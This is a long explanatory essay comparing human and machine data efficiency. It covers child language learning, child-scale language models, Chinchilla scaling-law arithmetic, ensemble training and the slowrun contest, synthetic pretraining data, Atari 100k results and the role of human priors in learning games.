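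With κ at 11.5, the formula implies that a month of listening at age three adds about 1,450 times as much evidence as a month at 18 months. If that acceleration continued, a month at age 18 would add about 150 million times as much as a month at age three, which is absurd, so the acceleration must fade at some point after three. Frank's data stop at 36 months, so they can't show when.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration is learning. The formula uses age as a stand-in for words heard, so anything that improves with age raises κ, including better memory and faster processing. Frank thinks both matter, along with children using the language they already know to work out new words. The checklists record what parents notice a child saying, so a child who understands "spoon" but can't pronounce it yet counts as not having learned it. Frank acknowledges that some of the growth may be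 in speaking ability. The study compares statistical fits and doesn't manipulate what children hear, so it can't establish a cause. It also can't reliably measure one child's acceleration from a few checklists.

For models, the result covers only small ones of an old design, trained on no more than 24 million words. In-context learning appears at much larger scales, and a model that can pick up a new word from one mention in its prompt is doing something closer to what Frank's preschooler does with "ibex". Large models' learning may therefore also accelerate, though only after far more text than a child gets. Frank mentions this possibility but didn't test it.

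### Models trained on one household

In the BabyView project, young children wear head cameras at home. Researchers can use the recordings to study how much a model's learning depends on the particular words a child hears, which a contest with a fixed corpus can't show. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained separate models on transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and others on mixtures of families. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per family and totaled 2.8 million.

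The researchers used an easier grammar test than BLiMP and removed every item containing a word that never occurred in the transcripts. GPT-2 models trained on one family's transcripts averaged 55%, and those trained on all the families' transcripts reached 67%. On tests of world knowledge and of reasoning about the properties of things, scores stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed by several points, and combining families' transcripts without increasing the total number of words didn't reliably raise scores. Scores on tests of meaning rose more steadily with the amount of text when the models were trained on conversations written by GPT-4, perhaps because those conversations cover more topics than one home does.

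Feng and colleagues also checked whether the words children learn later were harder for their models to predict. A word's probability under a model was related to the age at which children learn it, but predicted that age no better than the word's frequency did.

In October, Feng and Frank (2026) followed this up with a larger set of recordings in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They trained each model on 100,000 words from one of 16 children, about five days of listening at Frank's average rate. Every child's models predicted speech from that child's own home better than speech from other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, or about 1.7 times the probability for each word. The advantage was weaker but still present in recordings made 6 to 12 months later.

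Nearly all of this advantage came from vocabulary. Words missing from a model's training text made up 6% of the test and accounted for 95% of the effect. These words included names, household expressions and transcription errors. A much simpler program that counts sequences of up to five words produced almost the same pattern of similarities between homes. Even after the researchers tuned GPT-2's training, the simpler program predicted new speech better until the training text reached between 400,000 and 800,000 words, or three to six weeks of listening. Some of what small models learn at this scale is therefore little more than statistics about short word sequences.

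Spreading the 100,000 words over as many as 18 children made the models better at predicting speech from the whole group, but didn't clearly improve their grammar. Children face a harder version of this problem because they hear mostly one household, with its own names and routines, yet they learn a language they can use with strangers. Feng and Frank suggest that this may take stronger built-in biases than GPT-2 has, or help from the senses and other people, but their experiments don't test either explanation.

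### Head-camera video

Transcripts leave out what the child was looking at. The best-known attempt to include it used SAYCam, a collection of recordings from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from one child, with about 37,500 transcribed utterances, to train a network to match what people said with what the camera showed at that moment.

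The test gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's own recordings. The network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, roughly ten thousand times as many pairs of text and image, got about 67% on these words. But the smaller network had the advantage of training on recordings from the same home. Its accuracy fell to about 35% with photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, so it probably had the same trouble as Feng and Frank's text models with material from outside the household.

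The 61 hours were about 1% of the child's waking life over the period of the recordings. Such a small sample makes it more impressive that a fairly generic network can connect words with things, but it also makes any comparison with the child uncertain, because no one knows what the network would learn from the other 99%. The test also covered only 22 words, with four pictures to choose from each time, while a two-year-old typically says a few hundred words and can use them to ask for things.

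BabyView now has about 1,500 hours of video from many families. A single child is awake for about 11,000 hours between 6 and 36 months, at 12 hours a day, so the whole collection is about a seventh of what one child sees in that time. Meta's *Leaderboard* for a newer benchmark, EgoBabyVLM, compares models trained on this footage with models trained on other material, including adults' head-camera recordings and a curated set of captioned images. The test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence, built from words in each model's own training data. This removes one source of unfairness in tests of standard vocabulary, where a model can lose points for words it never came across.

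More hours of video wouldn't remove every difference between a child and a model. The child decides where to point the camera, picks things up, and can ask what they are. A model trained on the recording gets the resulting pictures but can't choose what to look at, pick up, or ask about.

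## Training a language model when text is scarce and compute is not

Most models trained on only as many words as a child hears were tiny, and larger models learn more from each token. A human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, while Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. Models may need so much text mainly because they are too small, and one with as many weights as a brain has synapses might learn from as few words as a person does.

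Patel raises and rejects this objection to his own argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He calculates that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data, which is still far more than people need. The calculation is roughly right, but it relies on a formula fitted to one way of training, which developers use to save compute rather than text.

### The Chinchilla law

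Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2 means that this probability was typically about 14%. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and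 D grow.

People call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann's team built to test its findings. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were off, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They read 240 of the original results off a chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

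Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. A larger model has a smaller size term, so it can reach the same loss with less text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula can also be used to estimate how much extra compute this takes.

| Weights | Tokens needed for Chinchilla's loss | Reduction in text | Training compute |
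|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | none | 1 |
| 280 billion | 540 billion | 2.6 times | 1.5 |
| 5 trillion | 265 billion | 5.3 times | 14 |
| 100 trillion | 211 billion | 6.6 times | 220 |
| Unlimited | 188 billion | 7.4 times | unlimited |

Chinchilla's predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text, and it was clearly better. Chinchilla used compute more efficiently but needed more text. They could have reached the same loss with only 540 billion tokens by keeping the larger model and using about one and a half times the compute.

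### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose developer has divided a fixed amount of compute between size and text in the way that gives the lowest loss. With N × D fixed, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. At the best division, the benefit of the extra size exactly cancels the harm from the missing text:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

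The size term is therefore β/α times as large as the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it reaches the same loss with D′ tokens, its data term alone must equal that sum:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging gives the reduction in data:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a factor of 8.5, and the corrected ones give 7.1. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Model size and data contribute about equally to the avoidable loss, so removing the size term lets the data term double without raising the loss. Both exponents are close to a third, so the data term doubles when there is about an eighth as much text.

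But many developers don't train compute-optimal models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with compute, because α and β are nearly equal. That ratio is about 20 by the corrected fit. A company that expects a model to be used heavily will often train a smaller one for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. Most of that model's avoidable loss comes from its size, so making it larger would save far more text than in Patel's case.

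The same steps give the saving for any starting point when the actual ratio of the size term to the data term replaces β/α. The last column below counts 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, as one lifetime up to age 18. By that measure, the Llama model trained on about 54,000 lifetimes of words.

| Constants | Saving from a compute-optimal start | Saving from 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens | Lifetimes of words still needed |
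|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022, rounded | 8.5 times | 55 times | 970 |
| Original, unrounded | 8.5 times | 78 times | 690 |
| Corrected | 7.1 times | 166 times | 320 |

The choice of constants triples the second saving, so nobody should take it too literally. There is also a problem with the formula itself. Patel relies on the fact that it adds the size and data terms independently, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact. The additive formula was several percent off for models with very little or very much text for their size. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

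L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

In the two large sets of training runs they concentrated on, the extra power k was between 0.31 and 0.45, whereas it is 1 in the Chinchilla law. This power doesn't affect the derivation above, because it applies equally to both models being compared. Their fits to the full sets of runs, with and without the extra power, give savings of 2.7 to 14 times from a compute-optimal start. For the Llama model, their new formula gives a saving of very roughly 40 times with one set of runs and 80 times with the other, which leaves about 1,400 or 700 lifetimes respectively.

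Patel is therefore right that the argument from size would fail even with different constants. Even in the most favourable of these calculations, an infinitely large model needs hundreds of lifetimes of text to match a fairly small commercial one.

### Comparing a brain with a very large model

The argument for larger networks is stronger when it is based on evolution. An animal can't live long enough to take in trillions of words, but it can grow more synapses if it eats more. Natural selection would then favour a huge network that learns from little data, whereas companies train fairly small networks on enormous amounts of text. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay whose author calls its thesis "unlikely", therefore proposes training a model with several trillion weights on a small, varied dataset, changing the weights by large amounts at each step. The essay predicts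 that such a model would perform badly until late in training and remember few details, but would then generalise much as people do.

If the Chinchilla law held at that scale, a brain-sized model with 100 trillion weights would still need 211 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, or about 750 human lifetimes of language. Growing from Patel's 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion would cut the text needed to reach that loss by only a fifth. In the most favourable case, the 5-trillion-weight model is itself compute-optimal, having trained on something like 100 trillion tokens, and the larger model could match it with about a quarter of the text.

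But we have little reason to trust the law at that scale. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion weights, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of those models had weights, and a lifetime of words is an eighteenth of the smallest of their training sets. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the least text relative to model size because the formula described them badly. Those runs had unusually high losses, so the law was too optimistic about the kind of training that a brain is supposed to resemble.

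The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget is 40 billion weights with one collection of web pages and about 70 billion with another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the law's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated in compute. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". This seems correct, but the language models' curve comes from a particular way of training a neural network, and another way might produce a different curve.

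Treating a synapse as one weight is mostly a convenience. Researchers needed a small multi-layer network to imitate a single cortical neuron closely, which would make a synapse worth many weights. But much of what happens inside a cell may have nothing to do with computation. The *Catapulting* essay points out that a strict conversion leads to odd conclusions either way. GPT-3 had roughly a thousandth as many weights as a brain has synapses, yet it seemed to know more than a thousandth of what a person knows.

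The essay also questions whether all those synapses are needed, since children who lose half of their brain early in life often develop well. This is weaker evidence against the size argument than it looks, because under the Chinchilla law, halving a model with 100 trillion weights would raise the amount of text it needs by only about 3%.

Equal loss is also a poor standard for comparing models with people. According to the essay, even GPT-2 seems to beat people at guessing the next token, although people are far better at nearly every other use of language. The calculations above show how much text one model needs to match another model's loss, but not what loss a model would need to reach to do what an adult does.

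### Training several models on the same text

Developers can get more out of a fixed amount of text by training on it more than once. In the experiments by Muennighoff's group, up to about four passes through the text (epochs) were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked what else a developer could do with a fixed text and unlimited compute. They expect this situation to become normal because web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute roughly quadruples each year.

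Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, the amount a person hears and reads by the age of 13 at Patel's rate. With the standard approach, models that were trained on the text too many times or had too many weights began to memorise it, and their loss on other text rose. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Anyone hoping to copy the brain's proportions would face this problem.

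Much stronger weight decay helped. It pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best standard recipe. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43. It would need 2.09 times as much to match the largest model actually trained with the stronger weight decay.

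Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better than making one model larger. The members of such a group, called an ensemble, start from different random weights and read the text in a different order, so they learn somewhat different things. Three models with 300 million weights each beat the estimate for a single infinitely large model. Extrapolating both the number and the size of the models to infinity gave an estimated loss of 3.17 and a saving of 5.17 times. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, achieved a saving of 3.75 times.

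Training this way took a great deal of compute. With the settings the researchers describe, each of the five models went through the text 16 times, so together they processed 16 billion tokens to learn from 200 million. Running the result needn't take as much compute. The researchers had an ensemble of eight small models write new text, then trained one small model on both this and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

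The same paper reports a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed for mathematics. The experiment started from an existing Llama model with 3 billion weights, so this figure counts only the data added after Llama's original training. Before any extra training, the model averaged 24% on three sets of maths problems. Training it on a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text raised the average to 39%. Eight copies trained on only 4 billion of those tokens reached 41% when their predictions were averaged.

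This result depends heavily on the comparison, because the 73-billion-token run used another team's settings, while Kim and colleagues tuned theirs. With the other team's settings and 4 billion tokens, a single model scored 31%. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the text raised that to 36%, and averaging eight models raised it to 41%. About half of the improvement therefore came from ordinary tuning, which might have helped the large run too. The method used much less mathematical text but probably no less compute, since each of the eight models was trained on its text more than once and together they probably processed about as many tokens as the run they outperformed.

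### The slowrun contest

The AI company Q Labs runs a public contest on this problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they like, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total achieved a tenfold saving in text within a few weeks of the contest's start.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach with a way to produce many models using less compute. During a single training run, q0 repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and saves a copy of the model each time the rate reaches a low point. Each new copy also learns to imitate the predictions of the copy before it. When q0 averages the copies' predictions, it gives more influence to the copies that help more on a small piece of text kept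 out of training.

The contest measures data efficiency by how much text a plain reference recipe would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this measure for several ways of using the 100 million tokens, all with models of 1.8 billion weights.

| Training method | Tokens processed, including repeats | Loss | Equivalent amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 1 epoch | 100 million | 3.80 | 230 million |
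| One model, 4 epochs | 400 million | 3.37 | 400 million |
| Eight models, 32 epochs each | 25.6 billion | 3.05 | 1.0 billion |
| q0, 256 epochs in total | 25.6 billion | 3.00 | 1.2 billion |
| q0, 960 epochs in total | 96 billion | 2.99 | 1.29 billion |

A single model that reads the text four times already gets a fourfold saving by this measure. Raising that to tenfold takes 64 times as much reading, and a further increase of nearly four times raises the figure only from 12 to 12.9. These numbers aren't comparable with Kim's 5.17, because Kim's baseline already included repeated reading and careful tuning, while the contest's reference recipe did not.

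The q0 paper also reports a 4.6-fold reduction in training epochs. The method needs only about 56 epochs to match what eight separate models achieve in 256. Both use the same 100 million tokens, so the gain is in compute efficiency. However, each q0 epoch takes more compute, because the model passes through some of its layers several times from the start of training, and training also uses the previous copy. Judging by the number of layers, the saving in compute is probably closer to threefold. The final system also takes a lot of compute to run. The best 256-epoch version averages 128 copies, although Mandal and colleagues found that 16 do almost as well.

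It is hard to say how close this brings a model to a child. At Patel's rate, a child has encountered 75 million words, or 100 million tokens, by the age of six and a half. The 960-epoch system got 49% on multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing gets about 25%. Few children of that age would do well on them either. Training corpora are tens of thousands of times larger than the number of words a person encounters in a lifetime, so the saving is small by comparison. Researchers have also measured the saving only on small datasets. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that the multiple should stay about the same with more text, but their largest experiments used 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a leading model's corpus.

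### Generated training data

Compute can also produce new training text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes, starts by finding pairs of similar documents in the training text. A model learns to write one document of each pair from the other, then writes new variations on the whole collection. The idea is that two articles about the same event share something that a model reading them separately may miss. The method uses an outside model to find the pairs, but no stronger model supplies the content.

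In the larger of two main tests, a model with 3 billion weights was trained on a trillion tokens, but only 50 billion different tokens of real text were available. Mixing in the generated documents worked better than repeating the real text 20 times. On questions that test knowledge, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much real text. Scores don't rise in proportion to data, so this doesn't mean the method was worth 12 times as much text. The final training runs being compared used the same number of tokens, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to find pairs, train the writer model and generate the documents.

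A stranger method starts with data that contains no words. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which updates each cell at every step based on its neighbours. Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of these changing grids before training them on text. To predict the next grid, a model has to infer the rule from earlier grids, and they hoped this skill would carry over to language. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, they reported a 5.7% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how many options the model is effectively choosing between for each token. They also found that the grids worked better at this early stage than ten times as many tokens of ordinary text, which would be a gain in both data and compute efficiency.

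Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) re-examined that result in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* and reproduced most of it, finding an improvement of 5.4%. When they changed the spread of the random starting values for the token representations, both models improved, but the one that had never seen a grid improved more, which eliminated the difference between them. Training on grids had apparently helped by making up for poor starting values.

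With total compute held equal and 100 million tokens of real text, using even a small share of the compute on artificial data gave worse results than using all of it to train repeatedly on the real text. The grids also didn't help a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens of text. Models gradually forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once ordinary training began. Mixing that data in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly change how well the models predicted text.

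The grids did help when Stern and colleagues used extra compute to add them to the full text training, and so did strings of nested brackets. Both improved on the best ordinary training with 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, even with the better starting values, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. The added training improved data efficiency but not compute efficiency, so a company with trillions of tokens has no use for it. But the gain appears at about the amounts of language that children learn from, where some practice at finding patterns can apparently make up for a little of the missing text.

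## Video games learned in two hours

Video games make it easier to separate how well people learn from what they already know. Researchers cannot erase an adult's memory, but they can redraw a game so that the player no longer recognises anything in it. A program can start the game with random weights, so it has no prior knowledge of it.

The standard games are from the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. In 2015, a program called DQN learned to play dozens of them from the screen and the score. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of non-stop play. Developers with fast simulators had little reason to save frames, and *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* shows that the most ambitious projects later used up to 90 billion, nearly 48 years of play. Meanwhile, the number of frames an algorithm needed to reach a fixed score halved every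 10 to 18 months.

### The Atari 100k test

Kaiser and colleagues proposed a much stricter test, Atari 100k, in 2020. A program starts each of 26 games from scratch and gets 100,000 steps. Each step holds the chosen button for four frames, which makes 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Researchers put the scores on a common scale:

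(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

On the normalized scale, random button-pressing gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human scores 14.6, a difference of 35.3 points. A program that scores 20.8 beats random play by 41.5 points, so its normalized score is 41.5 ÷ 35.3, or 1.18.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the human scores come from professional players, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reference as a person with two hours of play. People and programs therefore get about the same amount of practice. The best human scores are far above the reference. Human world records average about 1,230 on this scale, though a few games with extremely high scores probably inflate that number.

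*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for its program, which beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. The individual scores in the paper give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, but the difference doesn't affect the overall result. A handful of games raise the mean considerably, and without the five best, the other 21 average about 1.1.

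| Game | Human | EfficientZero V2 | On the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.19 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The program mostly wins fast games in which points come often. It loses games in which the player has to explore a maze or do many things in a row before scoring. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point only on reaching the other side. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that a program pressing buttons at random will almost certainly not get there within the limit, so it has nothing to learn from. DyMoDreamer's developers changed a setting for this one game to stop the program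 from wandering, in effect giving it knowledge that a person already has.

Equal scores after two hours also don't mean that a person and a program learned equally fast. People usually understand how a game works within minutes, and after that their reflexes may limit their scores more than their understanding does. A program has no lapses in attention, which gives it a big advantage in Breakout even if the person understood the game first.

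EfficientZero V2 still held the record in mid-2025. Newer programs that don't search ahead before each move have scored lower. The best of these in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) had a mean of 1.62 and a median of 0.77. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) reported an average of 0.96 over the middle half of the results. EfficientZero V2 gets about 1.3 by roughly the same measure.

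The program averages the outputs of five networks that learn separately. A single network of the same design scored 0.84, and a single network about five times larger scored only 0.72, so ensembles help here much as they do when training text is scarce. The five networks together took about eight times as much computing time as one.

The test also leaves out the hardest games. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the 26 as games that don't need advanced exploration or memory. For ten harder Atari games, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still reports training on 200 million frames, 500 times the Atari 100k limit.

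### Whether imagined practice counts

EfficientZero V2 learns so much in two hours partly because it practises in a learned simulation. One network compresses the screen into a short internal description. A second predicts how that description and the score will change after each possible action. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points will follow. Before each move, the program tries several actions in the simulation, spending more trials on those that look best. It then trains itself to choose the better action without these trials. It also revisits old stretches of play and uses its updated networks to work out which actions would have been better.

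None of this counts towards the 100,000 steps. In their tests on simulated robots, Wang and colleagues used 32 imagined steps for each decision. At that rate, 100,000 real steps would come with 3.2 million imagined ones, adding 59 hours of imagined play to the 1.85 hours of real play, not counting the time the program spends going over old play.

The argument for leaving out imagined steps is that they contain no new information about the game. A program imagines them from what it has already learned, including its mistakes. Wang and colleagues suspect that DreamerV3, a rival program that imagines 15 steps ahead, may look too far ahead and accumulate errors. Repeating real experience can also cause errors. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when an action earns points, a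 program can start to overrate the same action in the next, similar situation, which then raises its estimate for the first one again. More real play can correct such errors, so a real step is worth more than an imagined one.

The case for counting them is clearest with AlphaZero and its 40 million games against itself. AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games from the start and learned from no human games. If only outside examples count, it used none, and the formula of one divided by the number of samples gives it infinite sample efficiency. That can't be a useful comparison with people. A beginner who has read the rules of chess also has, in principle, everything needed to work out good moves, and still has to play for years. Someone who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000 games, about 550 times fewer than AlphaZero. (AlphaZero also ended up stronger than any person,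 so some of its extra games bought extra skill.)

The 40 million figure leaves out the many possible continuations AlphaZero searched before each move. Chess players also imagine continuations, and the 73,000 figure leaves those out too. People may also rehearse unconsciously, much faster than real play, though no one knows how much. The fairest comparison is probably between real games, with estimates of imagined practice given separately where possible.

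The number of real steps in Atari is fairly good evidence that two hours of play contain enough information to learn many of these games from scratch, which was far from obvious when programs needed 39 days. It provides little evidence about whether a brain and a program do a similar amount of work with that information.

### Games without the usual clues

EfficientZero V2 starts with random weights, while human players have long known that things fall and that monsters are dangerous. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a game in which a small figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and enemies, fetch a key and reach a door. Then they made versions that hid different clues but kept the same layout and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players, who were told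 only to finish quickly using the arrow keys.

| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the confusing background, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
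| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helps, but more general assumptions matter more. Players lost the most time when they couldn't tell which things on the screen were objects worth visiting, or couldn't assume that similar-looking things behave alike. Turning the game on its side so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to only about three minutes.

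With all the visual clues gone, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the effect, because there was a 30-minute limit and many players gave up, even though Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, the researchers trained a program on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to how long it took to learn, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Its type of network applies the same visual detectors to every part of the screen, so although the program started "from nothing", it had a built-in prior that things that look alike behave alike.

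Prior knowledge of what the pictures mean explains only part of the gap. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the meaning hidden, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the meaning cut the program's disadvantage from roughly 1,300 times as many key presses to 600. People solved the larger game even without visual clues, but it was too hard for the programs of 2018.

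But those people still knew a lot before they started, including that objects fall and continue to exist, that the left arrow moves the figure left, and that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers could hardly finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. No one has found a way to remove the rest of a person's knowledge, so the experiment can't show how well people would learn without it.

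Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people missed rewards hidden in the empty space because they walked straight to a princess, which ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human assumptions

Researchers can give a program assumptions similar to a person's, though they can't remove all of a person's own. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, called EMPA. Its built-in assumptions are that a game consists of objects of various types, that objects affect each other only by touching, that some of them chase or flee, and that the game ends when the last object of some type disappears. It also has fourteen kinds of interaction built in, such as destroying, teleporting or picking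 something up.

The program has to find out which of these rules apply. With ten types of object, there are more than 10³⁷ possible games. EMPA compares candidate rules by Bayes' theorem:

probability of the rules given what happened ∝ probability of what happened given the rules × prior probability of the rules

The model gives every set of rules the same prior probability, so nearly all of its prior knowledge lies in which rules it can represent. It then tries to make types of objects touch that it hasn't yet seen touch, and uses the most probable rules to plan how to win.

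Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each. Everyone saw only coloured blocks, so pictures of keys and monsters couldn't help. The measure of efficiency was

(levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken).

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people in about two thirds. A standard program, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The standard program needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and never won the others.

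The standard program was a weak baseline, though. People usually finished within 1,000 steps, when the program was still pressing buttons at random by design. Wang and colleagues' program might have done much better, but it didn't exist yet.

EMPA also had a large head start. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of a picture, and its designers described its possible rules in the same language used to write the games. The correct rules were therefore always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work if the possible rules matched the games less closely.

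Still, the result shows that ordinary Bayesian inference, search and a suitable set of assumptions are enough to learn a game in minutes, at least when the games are this simple. EMPA failed badly in many games when the researchers made it explore at random, so its assumptions about exploring were as important as those about objects. The result doesn't show that people learn this way, or that their learning algorithm is nothing special. People had to acquire their assumptions somehow, and they can drop the ones that a game contradicts.

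### What evolution could supply

Dubey and colleagues point out that babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group similar things at three to five months, but take until about 18 months to tell a safe step from a cliff. Babies acquire this knowledge in roughly the order of its importance in the experiment. A two-month-old has had only a little time to learn, so evolution probably supplies part of this knowledge or makes it very easy to acquire.

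In that case, a fair comparison might treat evolution as a person's pretraining. Patel rejects this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* because the human genome, at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold a trained network. The true figure is smaller still. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

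Patel's figure allows one byte for each base pair, but two bits are enough. At two bits per base pair, a model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's estimate, stored at one byte each, takes up almost 7,000 times as much space as the genome. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for each bit of the genome. The genome's size limits how much of our ancestors' experience can reach a child through the genes, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

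This is a strong argument against the idea that people are born with anything like a pretrained model's store of facts, but a weak one against useful priors, which can be very short. EMPA's list of fourteen interactions would take almost no space, and it made a difference of several orders of magnitude. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so a genome can also specify a working skill without listing the strength of every connection.

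Patel thinks evolution found good hyperparameters (settings such as the size of a network and how fast it learns) and good loss functions, which define what the learner tries to improve. Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, argued that the loss functions were the more important discovery. In an animal, these might include hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for company. Dubey's program is a small example of how much a good reward can help. It got a bonus for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict, and finished the smaller game in about 4 million steps. A standard program rewarded only at the end hadn't come close to finishing after 10 million.

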